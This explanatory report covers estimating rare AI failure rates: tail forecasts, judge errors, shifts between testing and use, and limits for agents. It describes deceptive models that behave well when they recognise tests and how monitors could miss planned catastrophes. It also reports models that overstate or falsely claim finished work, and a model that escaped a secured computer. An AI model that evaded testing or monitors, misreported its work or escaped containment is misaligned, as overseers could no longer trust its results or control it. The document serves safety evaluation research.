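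In all these experiments, the deployment was at most 1,000 times as large as the test, so the researchers could have tested it directly. They think the line could extend to billions of prompts. Checking that in advance would cost too much, but developers could check it afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest that before a release, developers state the misbehavior rates they expect, then compare them with the rates users encounter. Jones and colleagues also propose updating the line during deployment to warn developers when the highest probabilities approach a dangerous level.

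### Using measured probabilities instead of a line

Angell and colleagues avoid the fixed sentences by estimating the probability of any harmful answer with importance sampling. Their forecast also needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. Let F(τ) be the share of test prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same source, the chance that all of them are at or below τ is F(τ)^n. The chance that the worst one is above τ is therefore

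1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 2 of 2,000 test prompts are above τ, F(τ) is 0.999. Among 1,000 new prompts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is above τ.

They tested this on the 7,725 reworded requests from their rewording experiment. A random 30% was the test set, and the other 70% was the deployment set. The predictions matched the deployment set well at several thresholds. But with a random split, nearly every request has rewordings in both sets, so the experiment shows that the formula works for new wordings of known requests, but not whether it works for new requests.

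The formula also can't forecast beyond the worst test prompt. If no test prompt is above τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. A straight line can extend the forecast further, but this requires an assumption about the tail. Angell and colleagues suggest using the probabilities they measured in Jones and colleagues' method, which would remove the need for proxies.

### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

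In May 2026, Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the line's errors come from. Let M be the number of test prompts, and let q(y) be the score that one prompt in e^y exceeds. Its slope q′ measures how fast scores rise as prompts get rarer, and q″ measures how that slope changes. The forecast minus the actual highest score in deployment is

T + C − G + a remainder

T, the rank term, reflects chance in which prompts land in each set. It equals q′(log M) × ξ, where ξ is a random number with the same distribution for every model. With ten scores, ξ is positive on average, so T tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale its true rarity averages about 1.8 times that. For the tenth-highest score, the true rarity is only about 5% greater than the assigned one. The top score therefore tends to be too high for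 its assigned rank, which tilts the line upward.

In the worked example, q′ is 0.30. By Schwarzer and Niekum's calculation, the average forecast score would be about 0.63 too high for a deployment 100 times as large as the test. An error of that size would produce a forecast of 29% when the true one-in-100,000 probability is 10%. A different way of assigning ranks can remove this average error, but not the random variation around it.

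The curvature term C is proportional to −q″(log M) and depends on the model. If scores rise more and more slowly as prompts get rarer, the line overshoots and C is positive. If they rise faster and faster, the line undershoots and C is negative.

G, the occupancy term, is zero or positive, and when positive it makes the forecast too low. This happens when a rare cluster of dangerous prompts is missing from the test but present in deployment. G equals how far the cluster's highest score exceeds the highest score of all the other prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. If the test has none, the line would still forecast 10%.

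The remainder is small when the tail is nearly straight, but it can be as large as the rank term for some other shapes.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were also too low on real prompts. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high, perhaps because one model wrote all the prompts on each topic from the same instructions, which makes unusual clusters less likely. Real users are more varied, so their prompts may be a better guide to what a developer should expect.

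### Training a model to have a forecastable tail

If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting formula can fix the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test set and train the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set:

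L = Σ w_j × (Q̂_j − Y_j)²

Here Y_j is the j-th highest score in the deployment set, and Q̂_j is the line's forecast of it. The sum covers the scores too rare for the test set to reach. The weights w_j make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally.

A model can reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, for example, raising the test scores also raises the line. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore lets a score influence training only when that would lower the score. A separate penalty keeps the model's ordinary behavior from changing too much.

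The first experiment was a password game with Qwen3-0.6B. The model's instructions contained a secret password it must never reveal, and the prompts tried to extract it. About one prompt in 300 came from an automated attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training against leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6, although both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

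That measure covers only the first token of the answer, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the answer. In a check of longer answers from a 4-billion-parameter model, the original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers. After either kind of training, it leaked the password in none.

In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding traps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. The score was regret, the difference between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one. Forecast training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for reward cut it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected each forecast using past errors, the factors were 52 for forecast training and 26 for ordinary training. Forecast training also reduced the worst regret somewhat more than ordinary training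 did, to less than a third of its original value.

Schwarzer and Niekum built both experiments so that the test set would usually miss the dangerous cases, which is the situation their training addresses. The toxic WildChat prompts were harder, and the first attempts at both forecast training and ordinary safety training ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal, cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

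The training needs scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, so a developer who will make only one forecast might as well measure the tail directly. The training makes more sense when the developer has to make many forecasts from small tests, for example each time the model gets a new kind of task.

### A predictable tail can still be a large one

Forecast accuracy doesn't measure safety. A model is dangerous if the worst of 100,000 prompts makes it fail 90% of the time, even if a line predicted that rate correctly. In the original password game, Qwen3-8B leaked the password almost every time on many prompts, yet its forecast error before training was smaller than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's.

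A model can also become safer without becoming easier to forecast. If safety training lowers every score by the same amount, the tail keeps its shape and a rare cluster stays just as far above the line, so the forecast is as misleading as before.

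## How much danger can remain when the estimated failure rate is low?

A great deal of danger can remain. A low estimate is reliable only if the judge detects the harms that occur, the test inputs resemble those in real use, and the model behaves the same way in use as in testing. If any of these conditions fails, the true failure rate can be thousands of times higher than the estimate, even if the statistics were sound.

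### When the judge errs more often than the model

The judge described earlier wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Among ten million answers from a model that gives a harmful answer once in a million, it flags about 1,000 harmless answers and, if it misses nothing, 10 harmful ones. The measured failure rate is therefore about 101 per million, roughly 100 times the true rate.

That may look like an error on the safe side, but it can also hide a model getting worse:

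| Per million answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 100 | 80 |
| Measured failures | 101 | 85 |

The new model might set off fewer false alarms just because it writes more plainly. Its measured failure rate falls by 16% even though harmful answers become five times as common.

We could try to subtract the false alarms. If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true rate p gives a measured rate of m = sp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

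p = (m − f) / (s − f)

With s at 1, m at 101 per million and f at 100 per million, p is one in a million, which is the true rate. But if we overestimated f by 1%, at 101 per million, we would conclude that the model never fails. Measuring f to within 1% takes about 10,000 false alarms, so we would have to run the judge on about 100 million answers already known to be harmless.

Having people read only the flagged answers takes much less work than having them read all ten million, since only about 1,010 are flagged. But the readers have to be very accurate too. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the roughly 1,000 false alarms, they add 10 mistakes to the 10 real cases and double the estimate. They also never see the harmful answers that the judge missed.

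Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with SCARCE, their method for estimating how often jailbreaks succeed. When attackers are a small share of users, nearly all conversations are harmless, and the main source of error was harmless conversations that scored above the cutoff.

A judge that detects catastrophes can be tested on few or no real examples. The Alignment Research Center uses "catastrophe" for behavior that must never happen, such as destroying all life on Earth, so a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would not count. The Center's default plan is to use a weaker model that developers trust as the judge, and have it examine every action the stronger model proposes. The weaker model would have more time than the stronger one, and it could query the stronger model about parts of the plan, run separate experiments, and flag anything it couldn't interpret.

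Such a detector could still fail to recognize a catastrophe planned by a much smarter model. It could also raise false alarms about harmless actions, much as slightly altered images can fool an image classifier. The Center hopes to learn to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that the model chose because they look harmless. It has not made this a priority, because it thinks methods for estimating the probability of catastrophe are more likely to fail than the definition of catastrophe.

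If a good detector existed, developers could also use it to block dangerous actions. The Center assumes that checking every action a deployed system takes would cost too much. It also says that blocking an action could itself be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe alternative.

### When use differs from the test

Even with a perfect judge, an estimated failure rate applies only to the mix of inputs used in the test. Suppose a model fails half the time on one dangerous kind of input and once in 10 million on everything else. Suppose also that the dangerous kind makes up one in a million test inputs but is 1,000 times more common in use.

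| | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous inputs | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failures on dangerous inputs, per billion uses | 500 | 500,000 |
| Failures on other inputs, per billion uses | 100 | 100 |
| All failures per billion uses | 600 | 500,100 |

The failure rate rises more than 800-fold, even though the model hasn't changed and the estimate was exactly right for the test. This could happen within days if a jailbreak spread online. It could also happen if a company gave an agent a new job that regularly put it in a situation that was rare in testing. Training on CVaR at the 5% level protects only against shifts that make bad cases up to 20 times as common.

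Developers can prepare for a known danger by separately reporting the failure rate on dangerous inputs. Anyone can then multiply that rate, here 50%, by the share of dangerous inputs they expect. Wang and colleagues do this using the share of users who are attackers.

But this works only if the attacks stay the same, and their estimates needed a new correction for a new type of jailbreak. Variety is also hard to get. Wang and colleagues expanded a public benchmark from about 200 distinct requests to about 2,000 by adding variants. They considered even this too narrow to represent a real population of users, and they say the method does not cover open-ended use.

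If nobody thought of a kind of input, its share in the test may be zero, and it would still be zero after multiplying by 1,000. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding random noise to the training inputs to cover more possibilities. With enough noise, the distribution would include every possible input, including all those that cause a catastrophe. But most of these would be gibberish that no user would send.

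The Center's other suggestion is to treat a red team as a random process for writing inputs. Researchers would then estimate the chance that the team finds a catastrophic input, even if it has never found one. The inputs should be more realistic, but limited to the kinds this team might write.

### Estimates for agents barely exist

Almost all work on rare failures concerns text rather than actions. Dorman and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that rare event analysis for language models was "still in its infancy". In October, Liu and colleagues, who developed weighted ensemble sampling, still described it as being at an early stage. The earlier studies that Parulekar and Liu review estimate the probability of single tokens, complete texts or harmful answers to a fixed request. Yang and colleagues expect rare events to matter more as agents work longer without supervision, but they tested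 their own method on short texts. Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts did involve an agent, but it only had to cross a small grid.

Most of the published figures for realistic agents from 2025 and 2026 are direct counts, which provide little information about very rare failures. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Opus 5.5 attacked in none of 300 runs. By the rule of three, its true attack rate in those challenges could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would require about three million runs without an attack. At an hour each, those runs would take over 340 years one after another, or about four months with 1,000 copies running at once.

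Importance sampling is supposed to avoid the need for so many runs, but its weights become unstable in long runs. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per token the agent writes. Suppose that among the failing runs, each ratio typically varies by 10% around its average, independently of the others. The average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight is then 1.01 for one token and 1.01^T for T tokens. The table shows how many runs it would take to reach a typical error of 10% with a proposal that fails half the time.

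| Tokens written in each run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 440 |
| 1,000 | about 4.2 million |
| 2,000 | about 88 billion |

Direct sampling needs about 100 million runs to estimate the rate of a one-in-a-million failure, so in this example importance sampling needs more runs than direct sampling once outputs exceed about 1,300 tokens. Agents often write far more than that. Researchers could keep the importance weights stable by changing only a few decisions, such as whether to issue a delete command, but they would have to know which decisions matter.

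Multilevel splitting and weighted ensemble sampling copy partial runs that seem to be heading toward a failure and continue each copy separately. Copying a half-written answer is trivial, but with an agent, researchers would also have to copy the files, databases and accounts it had changed, and the state of its conversations with other people. They can do this in a simulated office but not in a real one.

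A simulation also determines which failures can occur during testing. If the simulated manager always replies within a minute, the test never shows what the agent does when an urgent problem comes up on a Saturday and nobody answers. The estimated failure rate could therefore be correct for the simulation but far too low for a real office.

A bad answer in a chat often affects only that conversation, but an agent takes real actions, and its mistakes can change what later agents encounter, as happened in AISI's test. The formulas for repeated uses then no longer apply, because they assume independent cases.

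Developers might estimate the probability of a long chain of events by measuring the probability of each step and multiplying. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent misreads an instruction (1 in 100), has permission to delete the backups (1 in 10), ignores a warning (1 in 100) and nobody steps in (1 in 10). The product is one in a million. But an agent that has misread the instruction may also treat the warning as irrelevant. If it then ignores the warning half the time, the probability rises to one in 20,000. Biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5 could link the steps in this way.

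### When the model can recognize a test

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue if it tried. Responsible testers avoid creating such situations by using fake money and isolated networks and by keeping the ability to shut the model down. A capable model can therefore have good evidence about whether it is in a test, and removing all that evidence could make the test itself dangerous.

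Suppose a model takes a harmful action on one task in 1,000 when it believes the task is real, and never when it suspects a test. It mistakes a test for real use once in 10,000 tests, so its failure rate in testing is one in 10 million. In real use, it recognizes that the task is real 90% of the time, so it fails on nine tasks in 10,000. That is 9,000 times the rate in testing, and running more tests would only make the estimate of the testing rate more precise.

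A model may behave better in tests than in use without any secret plan, because it has learned to be more careful on tasks that look like something a grader would check. Conversely, a model that is reckless only when it thinks the situation isn't real would look worse in tests than in use, as long as it recognizes real use, which Mythos 5 often didn't.

The Alignment Research Center argues that a red team would probably never see a deceptive model make a one-in-10-million slip, but that a good estimate of the tail could reveal it.

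The estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still distinguish a model that sometimes aims for a catastrophe from a harmless one, because the harmless model's rate should be far lower. Catastrophic actions are complicated, and the Center argues that a model can't stumble into one at random. In one example, the detector reacts only to actions that are extreme in 20 particular ways at once. If each has a probability of one in 100 and they are independent, the combined probability is one in 10^40. A model that sometimes aims for a catastrophe would produce all 20 together on purpose.

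This reply depends on the detector having some chance of recognizing the harm. If it recognizes only one catastrophe in a million, the deceptive model's detectable rate falls from one in 10 million to one in 10 trillion, which is still far above one in 10^40. But if the detector can never recognize certain catastrophes, and the model can identify them, the model can look perfectly harmless. False alarms also have to be rarer than detectable catastrophes. In this example, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000 would raise false alarms a billion times as often as it caught a real catastrophe.

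The tested inputs also have to include situations in which the model might fail. A deceptive model could behave well until a particular event that it expects and the testers don't. The Center says an estimate has to account for everything the model knows about its future inputs, but the Center doesn't yet have a method for this.

Finally, the estimate has to be possible to compute. The Center says accurate estimates are infeasible in general, and gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input solves a particular logic puzzle. If the puzzle has 100 random conditions, each ruling out one eighth of all inputs, the average probability that a random input solves it is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. This is a reasonable estimate for a randomly chosen puzzle, even if nobody can find a solution. But if training favored puzzles with many solutions, the estimate could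 be far too low. The Center hopes to build the estimate alongside training, so that it uses the same information that shaped the model. Nobody has shown that this works for a trained language model.

A deceptive model might not need to recognize tests to evade them. It could misbehave at random on one task in 10 million, whether or not the task is real. A test of a million tasks would miss this about 90% of the time, while a billion tasks in use would include about 100 attempts. Tail estimation is easier here than for a model that recognizes tests, because the rate is the same in testing and in use.

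### Would most of the danger come from mostly aligned models?

RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, published a short discussion about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. RohanS is Rohan Subramani, who asked other people working on AI safety about three claims:

1. Today's AIs try to do what their developers and users intend, with a reasonable balance between the two, on the vast majority of inputs.
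2. This will remain true up to the first superintelligent AIs.
3. Even if people only ever build AIs like this, the existential risk from misalignment is above 10%, because of how they behave on the few remaining inputs.

Subramani thought the first claim was about 90% likely to be true, and the second about 80% likely if the first is true, so the probability that both are true is about 72%. Subramani also believed the third claim, but saw a 20% chance of changing their mind about it within six months.

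Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the third claim. Cotton-Barratt thought that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, but that AIs that rarely have bad goals make that outcome considerably more likely. Cotton-Barratt guessed, without much confidence, that they at most double the risk.

Doubling the risk matters because rare misalignment then accounts for half of it. If the chance of disaster is 10% without rare misalignment and 18% with it, the risk is 1.8 times as high, and rare misalignment accounts for 8 of the 18 percentage points, a little under half. Rare misalignment could add this much risk if, for example, an AI helping to train its successors misbehaved once and gave all of them an unintended goal. That one rare failure would produce models that are consistently misaligned.

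Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, responded by asking whether the first claim is true of human slaves. Enslaved people might do what their owners intend nearly all the time and still want to escape. If AIs are like this, good behavior on most inputs is weak evidence about their goals. The distinction between rare and consistent misalignment also becomes less clear, because a model could have the same unintended goal all the time and act on it only when it had a good chance of success.

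Researchers also disagree about the first claim. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that models often oversell their work, play down problems and say they have finished when they haven't, mostly on harder and larger tasks. If so, the claim may be true of most inputs mainly because most requests are easy, and it could become false as people give AIs harder work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

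A low failure rate on ordinary tasks can't show whether a model has good goals and rare lapses or has bad goals and is waiting for an opportunity to act on them, because either model would rarely fail on those tasks.

### When to assume the worst and when the average is enough

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. The clearest is that something is working against you. A deceptive model can search for a devastating action that its overseers will miss, so it doesn't help much that only a tiny share of possible actions would be devastating. But if a bad outcome would be a matter of luck, the relevant measure is its actual probability. For example, if half of the models that training might produce are safe, and training doesn't favor unsafe ones, the chance of getting a safe one is 50%.

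Shlegeris also points out that many unlikely problems can add up. If a project could end in disaster in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one is about 10%. So it can be worth working on each of them, even though none seems likely. Assuming the worst about everything at once is less useful, since probably no system could pass under those assumptions.

In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, describes the opposite case, where no small set of decisions is important by itself. Only average performance matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Christiano uses this case to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of making a system robust.

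Suppose an agent buys office supplies and can spend at most $500 a day, and its developer needs two weeks to notice a problem and retrain it. The agent can waste at most $7,000 in that time, so the company can deploy it, monitor its average performance and correct mistakes as they appear. If the company lets the same agent manage a $10 million account, the agent could lose all of it in an afternoon. Its failure rate may be no higher than before, but the company now needs a good estimate of the risk of rare, large losses before the agent starts.

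Limiting what an agent can do is therefore a partial substitute for knowing exactly how often it fails. But a limit that keeps losses small for one company may not keep total losses small. If 10,000 companies use the same agent and a bad update makes every copy fail at once, losses of $7,000 each add up to $70 million. The agent must also be unable to get around the limit. An early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured computer.
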